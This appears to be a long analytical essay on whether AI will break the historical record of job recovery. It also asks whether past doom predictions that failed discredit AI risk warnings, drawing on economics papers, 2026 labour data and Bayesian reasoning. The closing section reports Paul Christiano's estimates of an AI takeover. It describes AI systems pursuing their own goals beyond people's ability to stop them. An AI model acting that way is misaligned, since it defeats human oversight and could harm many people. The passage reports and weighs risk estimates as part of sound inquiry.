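Survivorship bias affects the optimistic version. The record employment rates that The Economist cites come from the OECD, whose members are mostly countries where industrialisation succeeded. British totals also leave out people abroad, such as the spinners and weavers in India who lost customers to cheap cloth from Lancashire. Historians still disagree about how many of them lost their livelihoods.

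A national employment total combines growing places with declining ones, so it can rise while some places lose work. The number of Britons in work rose by millions during the same decades in which work for women became scarce in half of Schneider's matched parishes. Totals also recover partly because displaced workers grow old and die while their children enter the workforce. The share of people in work can therefore return to its old level even if nobody who lost a job ever finds another.

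The surviving records are uneven too. Schneider suggests that economists overlooked the spinners because their work was irregular and done by women, and because there were no official statistics to analyse. A list of automation episodes with no known exception may therefore partly reflect which episodes were measured. Schneider and his colleague Jonathan Jayes have since found other cases where machines replaced jobs, some of which led to long-term unemployment.

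At most, this history supports the claim that total employment in market economies recovered over decades. The wait for new work varied widely. Young women in American cities found other work soon after telephone exchanges were automated, while many English parishes still had too little work for women about 60 years after the first spinning machines. The losses fell mainly on people who already held the affected jobs, and the new jobs often went to others.

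## Does the jobs record carry over to AI?

Total employment recovered after earlier waves of automation. Whether it will recover after AI depends on what caused those recoveries and whether the same cause will still operate. In the best-known account, *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Making a shirt, for example, takes spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also design, accounting and sales.

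### The task model

In this model, new technology changes the demand for workers in three ways:

1. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers labour's share of income (the displacement effect).
2. Production becomes cheaper and output grows, so employers need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do (the productivity effect).
3. New tasks appear in which people are better than machines, which raises labour's share again (the reinstatement effect).

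Suppose an economy produces output worth 100 through 100 equally important tasks, and people do 60 of them. In the simplest version of the model, workers then receive 60 percent of income, or 60. If machines take over six of their tasks, labour's share falls to 54 percent. If output rises by only 5 percent, total pay falls to 56.7 (54 percent of 105). Output would have to rise by more than 11 percent for total pay to grow. But if six new tasks for people then replace six old ones that machines were doing, labour's share returns to 60 percent and, with output still at 105, total pay rises to 63.

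Automation alone can raise or lower the demand for workers, depending on how much money it saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies," such as automated customer service, which replace workers but save little money.

They argue that the good historical record depended on new tasks. Without them, people would have had a shrinking set of old tasks and a steadily falling share of national income. As American farmers mechanised between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. But production was shifting from farming to industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as factories and offices created new kinds of jobs.

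### New tasks since 1987

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect contributed to the growth of total American pay per capita. Smaller effects account for the rest of the growth.

| Yearly contribution to total pay per head | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total growth | 2.5% | 1.33% |

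Before 1987, new tasks almost exactly offset displacement. Afterwards they offset only half of it, and over 30 years the shortfall reduced the demand for labour by about 10 percent. Total pay per head still grew, but hardly at all after 2000. The record of job creation therefore held through a long period in which its main support, the creation of new tasks, was weakening.

These estimates are indirect, because nobody counts tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured changes in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and the cost of capital could not explain. They attributed unexplained falls to displacement and unexplained rises to new tasks. The estimates are consistent with other evidence, since they show more displacement in industries with many robots and more new tasks in those with many new job titles. But Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that a change in employers' power over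 wages, which the Economic Policy Institute traces to weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage, could distort the results.

Later estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo show the same trend. Robohub reports that in industries adopting automation, displacement was 17 percent of jobs and new work 19 percent in 1947–87, compared with 16 percent and 10 percent in 1987–2016. Because the second period was shorter, displacement per year still rose, though by less than in the earlier estimates.

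Acemoglu and Restrepo think the creation of new tasks more likely slowed because incentives changed than because the economy ran out of ideas. Incentives changed, in their view, partly because the US tax code subsidises equipment and taxes employment. If they are right, governments could help reverse the slowdown.

### What if machines can do the new tasks too?

New tasks help workers in this model because Acemoglu and Restrepo define them as tasks in which people have the advantage. They mention in a footnote that some new tasks suit machines better. The record would end if machines did each new task better and more cheaply than people almost as soon as it appeared.

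In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into much smaller pieces than job descriptions do. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result, all of which people already did. If every new job recombines the same elementary tasks, then AI that can perform every task people can, which Korinek and Suh call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can also do jobs that nobody has invented yet.

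AI that can do most of a job does not necessarily replace the people who do it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they do within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet the United States is short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, judge urgency, talk to colleagues and sign reports. Their case supports optimism about AI that takes over some tasks within a job, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that could take over the rest.

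### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that people might still have work even if a machine were better at everything. He bases this on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than others would. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

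In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value when used for a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 when used for electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor keeps the job.

The outcome changes if computing power becomes abundant. Suppose the AI's fivefold advantage means it can match an hour of the doctor's work with a fifth of that computing power. The price of computing then limits what the doctor can charge.

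| Price of the computing power | AI's cost of matching one doctor's hour | Most the doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (scarce) | $400 | $200, the value of the appointment |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 (abundant) | $10 | $10 |

The doctor can find work in every row, but in the last row the wage may not cover rent. Comparative advantage implies that some work will be worth paying a person to do, but it doesn't imply any particular wage.

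Smith replies that abundance won't make computing cheap in this sense, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for AI, and these will keep its price up. This claim about future demand may be true, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage. Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world so different from the one economists built the model for.

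Smith's conclusion is more modest than his title, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In a 2026 repost, he complains that readers took him to be promising good jobs, when he had said only that they were possible if something limited AI without limiting people. A shortage of chips would do that, but a shortage of energy or land would limit people too. He now favours some legal restriction on data centres.

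### Wages under advanced AI

Korinek and Suh model how wages change as machines learn to do more tasks. They assume that a machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do, and that tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. The table applies their formulas to one of their cases, an economy with strong complementarity and ten times as much machine capacity as labour. Output and wages both start at 1.

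| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because machines do more of the other tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers also crowd into fewer tasks, and once machines can do more than about 82 percent of tasks, this effect outweighs the first and wages fall. At 91 percent, so few tasks still require people that some workers do the same work as machines, and an hour of their time is worth no more than an hour of a machine's. An economist who watched only wages would have seen them rise until machines could do about four fifths of all tasks.

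More machines can delay the fall in wages. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the wage is 1.0 if machine capacity is four times labour and 6.6 if it is ten times labour. Once machines can do every task, the wage is 1.0 regardless of machine capacity. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek adds in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may decline if automation is too fast, even if some tasks always remain for people.

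Whether wages keep rising in the long run depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Wages can rise forever if there is no maximum and enough hard tasks always remain. If there is a maximum, automation eventually reaches the last task and wages collapse, which happens after 20 years in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios and after five in another. Past employment cannot show which assumption is right, because both are consistent with a long period of rising wages.

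*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that markets are competitive, that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines then take over all the work essential for growth. People may keep some inessential work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but they will earn no more than it would cost to have a computer do it. Total income keeps growing while wages level off, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. If AI also speeds up science, wages in the model keep rising, but more slowly than total income.

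Yet Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and be better off. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the earlier economy in Restrepo's proof uses no computing power at all. In the table above, the wage likewise ends at 1.0, its level before machines could do anything. Both results allow a large fall from today's wages.

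The guarantee also fails if the zone without AI has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both.

### Horses

Competition for resources makes the comparison with horses uncomfortable. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew during the railway age, because trains brought more goods that horses then had to haul from the stations. Anyone extrapolating in 1900 would have had a long record of new transport technology increasing the demand for horses. That pattern ended when engines could do the hauling, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

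Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. According to Smith, this didn't save them, because the land for stables and the human effort of looking after them had more profitable uses.

There are three common replies to the comparison with horses. The first is that people own assets, whereas horses owned nothing. The second is that people vote, and Smith expects most governments to stop AI from taking the energy that citizens need. The third is that people want other people for their own sake, as friends, performers or priests. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

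Assets and votes are good reasons to expect that people would not share the horses' fate, but they protect incomes rather than jobs. A country could pay everyone a share of the profits from AI while few people worked, and the jobs record would still be broken. Many people also own very little, so their protection would depend on how governments distributed the gains. Only the demand for human company would preserve work. Nobody knows how large that demand would be, and people now keep far fewer horses for pleasure than they once kept for work.

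The horse comparison shows that technology can make a kind of labour uneconomic after a long period of raising demand for it. But it is a single case chosen for its outcome, so we can't use it to estimate how likely that is for people.

### The American labour market in late 2026

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in a month when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The drop in unemployment looks good for the optimists, but it happened because the workforce shrank by 178,000. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire. But hourly wages had risen by 3 percent in a year, less than inflation of 3.7 percent, which would be surprising in a severe labour shortage. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*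 cites interest rates and inflation as reasons for weak hiring, and neither has much to do with automation.

Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, finds that the share of prime-age adults in work is close to its record high. Software developers' share of the American labour force is also near its peak, although AI now writes much of their code. Smith thinks this is because developers have new tasks, and spend more time deciding what the AI should write, checking the results and fitting them into products. If he is right, the mechanism behind the historical jobs record is still working in one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

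The evidence on the other side is mostly about particular groups of workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. That figure does not show how many of these workers found jobs elsewhere, as young women did after AT&T automated its telephone exchanges.

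The most quoted comparison is less informative. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, and estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs. The difference of 111,000 is not a reliable measure of the net jobs AI has created. The layoff count covers only announcements that mention AI, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), and the construction jobs may disappear when the buildings are finished. Neither figure includes people whom employers decided not to hire.

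Companies' explanations are also unreliable. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that companies attributed only 1,200 layoffs to AI in October, compared with an average of about 5,000 a month since the count began. Companies now blame the economy more often. That could mean AI is replacing fewer people, or only that executives have stopped mentioning it.

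### What would tell the two views apart?

Steady employment is strong evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will eventually do both new tasks and old ones. Suppose an optimist would have given a 90 percent chance of unemployment below 5 percent in late 2026, and a pessimist who expects near-total automation in the 2030s would have given 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so someone who began evenly divided between the two views should now be 53 percent confident in the optimist's.

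Pessimists have good reasons to expect calm at this stage. Only about a quarter of American companies use AI, according to figures reported by CFi.CN, and the construction boom supports employment while companies adopt it. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise through most of the transition. Layoffs may also come late. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions. But if pessimists never say when the calm should end, their theory can't be tested.

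Other measurements would separate the two views better.

| Measurement | If people keep getting the new work | If AI takes the new work too |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs recently invented tasks | Mostly people, for years | Mostly AI, soon after the tasks appear |
| Young people shut out of exposed occupations | They find comparable work elsewhere | Fewer of them have jobs at all |
| Labour's share of income in industries that use AI heavily | It recovers after an initial fall | It keeps falling as output grows |
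| AI's full cost of matching an hour of human work | It stays above the wage in many jobs | It falls below a living wage in nearly all |
| Employment after the next recession | It returns to its earlier level | It recovers only partly, even when output has |

Each of these has other possible causes. For instance, employers' growing power could lower labour's share, and bad economic policy could slow a recovery. The time laid-off workers take to find a new job is also a useful measure, but only when compared with earlier disruptions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that finding a job now takes about five weeks longer, with workers aged 35 and over hit hardest. The article compares this with the past 40 years, when total employment kept growing, so the finding does not yet favour either view.

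The most direct test is to check who performs the new tasks, but existing statistics are poorly suited to this. The census indexes that Autor and colleagues used appear only once a decade. To see whether AI is taking over new tasks, researchers would need to identify the tasks within months of their appearance and then record how long employers keep hiring people to do them.

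## Have predictions of doom always failed?

The record of failed prophecies is harder to check than the record of jobs, because nobody keeps statistics on predictions of doom. People who say that these predictions have always failed also tend to lump together at least five kinds of statement:

- Dated religious prophecies. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844.
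- Forecasts of famine or shortage, such as Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s.
- Fears about customs and inventions, for example that television would stop people reading.
- Conditional warnings, in which someone predicts harm unless people act.
- Stated probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance of disaster within a year.

Miller's prophecy clearly failed once its date passed. A conditional warning fails only if people ignore it and no harm follows, and a year without disaster is very weak evidence against an estimated 10 percent chance of one. The predictions also have different grounds, and the failure of a religious prophecy is no reason to doubt a scientific warning. In *Memetic Judo #1*, an online guide to answering arguments about AI risk, Will Petillo notes that most doomsday claims have been religious and that only a few had the support of many experts on the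 subject.

Finding out whether warnings are worth heeding would require sorting past cases by whether people warned of a harm and whether it happened.

| | Harm followed | Little or no harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| People warned | Asbestos, leaded petrol, overfishing | Famines of the 1970s, saccharin and cancer |
| Few people warned | X-ray treatment of infected tonsils | Most inventions |

The slogan that predictions of doom always fail counts only the warnings that proved false. Other warnings came true. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* describes cases in which governments ignored early warnings. Asbestos later caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from cancer, and fisheries collapsed in Canada, California and Scotland. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has a chapter on lead in petrol. Harm has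 also come without a warning. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (1996), the sociologist Mazur describes how doctors shrank his tonsils with X-rays in 1944. Thousands of children received this treatment, which was considered progressive, and decades later researchers found that it caused thyroid cancer.

Defenders of the slogan can answer that none of these harms was doom. But if doom means the end of civilisation, the same rule has to apply to the failures. Fears about television, saccharin and fast trains then drop out of the record, and it becomes much shorter than the slogan implies. (The top left box would also be empty whatever the danger had been, at least for human extinction, since nobody would be left to fill it in.)

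### Does alarm follow the public mood?

The best case for the slogan is Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium, which is mainly about when people become afraid. In the 1860s, British intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. After the First World War, the fear that technology would destroy civilisation suddenly became widespread. People's fears have since shifted from fallout to nuclear winter and from pollution to global warming, while fears of engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines never caught on. Landau-Taylor thinks that people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the argument for it.

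If he is right, widespread alarm is weak evidence of danger. Suppose the public becomes alarmed about 80 percent of real dangers and 60 percent of imaginary ones. Alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which raises a 10 percent prior probability of danger to about 13 percent. If the public is equally likely to be alarmed either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent. The alarm can then be ignored, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

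Landau-Taylor also counts as failures some predictions that have not been tested. Fears of fallout and nuclear winter concern the effects of a large nuclear war, which has never happened. He gives other reasons to doubt them, such as the behaviour of smoke from wildfires and burning oil wells, but those are arguments about physics rather than a record of failed predictions.

His example from 1932 can be tested, because the war it concerned took place. In a parliamentary debate on disarmament, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that aircraft would do more than any other force to destroy it. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, predicted that civilisation would end unless governments restrained air warfare.

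War began seven years later. Bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of all deaths. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations in about a decade.

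Baldwin was therefore right that a great war was coming and that bombers would burn cities, but wrong about the end of civilisation and about which weapons would kill the most people. If predictions are sorted only into right and wrong, his speech counts as a false alarm, yet a Londoner who built a shelter because of it would have done well. If today's warnings about AI are wrong in the same way, the result could still be the worst disaster in living memory.

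The example also weakens the idea that alarm comes from mood rather than danger. People in 1932 were afraid because they had just seen what industrial weapons could do, and Landau-Taylor agrees that they reasoned correctly in expecting the weapons to become more destructive.

### Attempts to count

In the largest study of false alarms, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. They concluded that the claim was right in only four.

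*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, examines 88 alleged false alarms, not a sample of all alarms. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Four publications, several of them by critics of regulation, supplied most of the cases. If most of these cases turned out to be real or unsettled risks, that weakens the claims of the people who called them false alarms, but it doesn't show what share of all alarms are false. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers goes beyond this evidence.

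Their definition also keeps the number of false alarms low, because a case counts only if regulators acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. They judged about a third of the cases to be real risks and the evidence on another third to be still unsettled. They excluded the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism because no government restricted the vaccine, although most people would call it a clear false alarm. They counted acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, even though most forests showed no known harm at the time. Like Baldwin's speech, the acid rain warning was partly right, and someone else could have counted it as a false alarm.

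In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) makes a sharper objection, arguing that Hansen and colleagues labelled risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Such criteria can classify even a non-existent risk as real, which could explain why so few false alarms turned up.

One of the four that qualified rested on a short historical record. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. As far as American officials knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 also suggested to them an 11-year cycle, but three epidemics provide only two intervals, and on that cycle the next one was not due until 1979. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were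 vaccinated and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came.

A better sample exists for an earlier period. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a list of public controversies about technology, and Mazur later went back to 31 health warnings on it from 1948 to 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he judged 18 of them valid and 13 mistaken. Lawless drew up the list before scientists had settled many of the disputes, so neither he nor Mazur could simply have collected the failures. Mazur's book was also one of Hansen and Tickner's main sources. He counted 13 false alarms among 31 warnings, while they found four among 88 cases that critics had already picked out as false, which shows how much the count depends on the definition of a false alarm.

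Mazur's results support part of Landau-Taylor's argument. Warnings that the press hyped were just as likely to be valid as warnings it treated routinely. Warnings were valid less often when the news was already full of other health threats. Those that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were valid more often than those from officials or campaigners.

If 58 percent of health warnings were valid, that is strong evidence against the claim that warnings are always wrong, but it is not an estimate of the chance that a warning about AI is right. None of the 31 warnings concerned the end of civilisation, and far more would have to be true for machines to take control of the world than for a pesticide to harm people.

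### The Ehrlich and Simon bet

The most famous test of a gloomy prediction was a bet that ran from 1980 to 1990. The economist Julian Simon believed that people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes, and he invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he expected to become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 worth of each. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

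Commentators often cite Simon's win over Ehrlich in their bet on metal prices as proof that fears of scarcity are foolish. To see how much luck was involved, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, worked out who would have won in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of them. Simon happened to bet at the start of one of the 15 worst decades for metal prices in the data.

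Other methods give different winners. Human Progress' *Luck or insight*, a reply to Kiel and colleagues, divides the price of the metals by workers' hourly pay, which shows how long someone has to work to buy them. It also gives a version that leaves out war years, because the original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when the bet ended. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scores each metal separately in each calendar decade.

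| Method | Share of bets that Ehrlich would have won |
|---|---|
| Inflation-adjusted prices, ten-year periods | 61% |
| Inflation-adjusted prices, 25-year periods | 59% |
| Each metal separately, by calendar decade | About half |
| Prices relative to hourly pay, ten-year periods | 46% |
| The same, without war years | 30% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. The 98 periods that Kiel and colleagues examined overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades. Dividing prices by pay also measures affordability rather than scarcity. If pay rises faster than the price of copper, people can afford more copper even while it grows scarcer.

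Suppose the price of the five metals had a 50 percent chance of falling over the decade if Simon's theory was right and a 30 percent chance if Ehrlich's was. Simon's victory then has a likelihood ratio of 1.67, which would move someone from even odds to 62 percent confidence in his theory. Long-run figures are more informative. Our World in Data finds that the prices of the five metals have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. That supports Simon, though Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices measure only how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much of everything remains.

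Metal prices were a side issue for Ehrlich, whose main predictions were about food. He expected huge famines, but the food supply per person has grown. He also said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Those confident, failed predictions count against his judgement much more than losing $576.07 in a bet on metal prices.

### Feared inventions that are still in use

In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the pseudonymous blogger algon33 argues that many of the fears listed as foolish came true. These lists usually include fears of writing, trains, electricity and coffee houses. Machines did put hand spinners and other textile workers out of work, writing did make people value memorisation less, and rebels did meet in coffee houses. He accepts that the changes did less harm and more good than people had predicted, and thinks most of them were worthwhile. But he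 points out that the people making this judgement grew up with the results, and that those who gave the warnings might feel vindicated by modern life.

His examples are hand-picked too. People have made so many predictions of ruin that someone could probably find a dozen with some truth in them. The essay is a good answer to anyone who thinks the feared changes never happened, but it can't show how often such fears are justified.

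The usual lists also have survivorship bias. If people had raised alarms about 100 technologies, and 40 had proved so dangerous that society gave them up, someone who looked only at technologies in daily use would find 60 alarms, all false. Between 1917 and 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with luminous radium paint and shaped their brushes on their tongues. By 1931, according to Mazur, 18 of them had died. Radium paint doesn't appear on lists of inventions that people foolishly feared, because nobody would now use it that way. The machines that shoe shops used to X-ray customers' feet are missing for the same reason.

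Some technologies became safe only after people changed them. New Yorkers in the 1880s rightly feared the electric wires above their streets, which killed people. Electricity is safe today partly because engineers insulated wires, buried them and added fuses. This is encouraging for AI if its failures are small enough for people to learn from, but less so if the first serious failure could be too large to recover from. Whether it could be is one of the main points in dispute.

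### Warnings that prevented the harm

A prediction of disaster can also fail because people acted on the warning. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent billions on repairs, and very little went wrong.

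If people took precautions that had a 90 percent chance of preventing harm from a real danger, the absence of harm favours the view that there was never any danger by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. If nobody took precautions and a real danger had a 90 percent chance of causing harm, the ratio is 10. A list of failed warnings is therefore of little use unless it records what people did about each one.

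The evidence that prevention averted disaster is strong for ozone and mixed for the year 2000 bug. Scientists had measured the ozone damage over Antarctica and traced it to CFCs, and a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues suggested that unregulated CFCs would have destroyed two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Programmers had found year 2000 faults that needed repair, but countries such as Italy, which started late and spent much less, also had few serious problems. They may have benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. Still, their experience suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated and that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary.

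Writers on both sides can interpret prevention in favor of their own view. Landau-Taylor lists pollution among the failed apocalypses because industry proved able to clean itself up, but he notes that most wealthy countries made it do so by law in the 1970s. At the opposite extreme, Petillo lists four doomsday scenarios that had expert support (overpopulation, ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war), credits global action with averting or mostly averting the last three, and concludes that such scenarios usually describe real threats to human existence. He admits that he compiled the list from memory. Four cases are as few as the optimists usually offer, ozone loss would probably not have killed everyone, and nobody can observe a world in which governments made no effort to avoid nuclear war.

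### What a failed warning shows about the next one

In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned only that each dose might kill, not that it would.

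How much trust a warner should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose someone is evenly divided between a warner, who puts the chance of disaster at p on each occasion, and a sceptic, who puts it at zero. After n occasions without a disaster, the probability that the warner is right is

(1−p)ⁿ / (1 + (1−p)ⁿ)

Alexander gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2 percent risk of leading Russia to use a nuclear weapon, and a 50 percent chance that it carries no risk. If the risk is 2 percent, the chance of three deliveries without nuclear use is (0.98)³, or about 0.94. Three such deliveries therefore lower the probability that the risk is real only from 50 to 48.5 percent.

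| Chance of disaster in each warning | Trust after 3 failures | Trust after 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Suppose a reader starts out trusting a warner and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic puts the risk of disaster at zero. If the warner puts the risk at 90 percent each time, the reader should initially put it at 45 percent. After three warnings pass without disaster, the warner has lost nearly all credibility, and the reader should put the risk at 0.09 percent. If the warner instead puts the risk at 2 percent each time, 109 warnings would have to pass without disaster before the reader's trust in the warner fell to 10 percent.

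The table assumes that the risk is the same each time. Alexander accepts this for some warnings, such as a claim before every election that a certain party will end democracy if it wins. But the drug's risk rises with the dose, so surviving one dose is a poor guide to the next. A simple comparison gives both cases a 5 percent chance of disaster at the first step. In the constant case, there is a 50 percent chance that every step carries a 10 percent risk, and otherwise no step carries any. In the rising case, there is a 50 percent chance that the drug becomes deadly at one of the ten available doses, each equally likely, and otherwise all ten are harmless.

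| Safe steps so far | Risk at the next step if risk is constant | Risk at the next step if it rises with the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 2.8% | 9.1% |

In the rising case, the patient is right to become more confident that the drug is harmless. After nine safe doses, the chance that any dose is deadly has dropped from 50 to 9 percent. But all the remaining risk is in the tenth dose, which makes it almost twice as risky as the first was.

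Alexander applies this to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of very large AI models. Opponents said campaigners had already worried about models a hundred times smaller, which proved harmless. Alexander replies that AI must become dangerous at some level of capability, so it makes sense to check at each step, and that asking for a test is not the same as predicting a disaster.

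His reply works better for some dangers than for others. It would be very strange if no future AI could ever help someone attack a power grid, just as it would be strange if no dose of a drug were toxic. It is much less certain that AI will eventually take control from humanity. Someone who thinks a takeover may be impossible at any level of capability should lower their estimate of the risk with each safe step, just as the patient grew more confident in the drug. The reply also defends only people who gave modest probabilities, since anyone who was sure that a particular model would be catastrophic has been wrong.

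### A warning from November 2026

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) adds that he saw "meaningful risks" even within six to 12 months.

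A week after calling the risk "high" over a longer period, Paul Christiano gave a figure for the next year. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a figure near 50 percent over three years if the companies take no proactive steps.

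The table shows how much a period without a takeover should change the beliefs of someone who initially thought Christiano's view and the view that there is no risk were equally likely to be right.

| Chance of a takeover | Likelihood ratio for "no risk" if none occurs | Confidence in "no risk" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in one year (his figure) | 1.11 | 53% |
| 30% in three years (illustration of "high") | 1.43 | 59% |
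| 50% in three years (reported, if companies take no steps) | 2 | 67% |
| 90% in three years (illustration of near certainty) | 10 | 91% |

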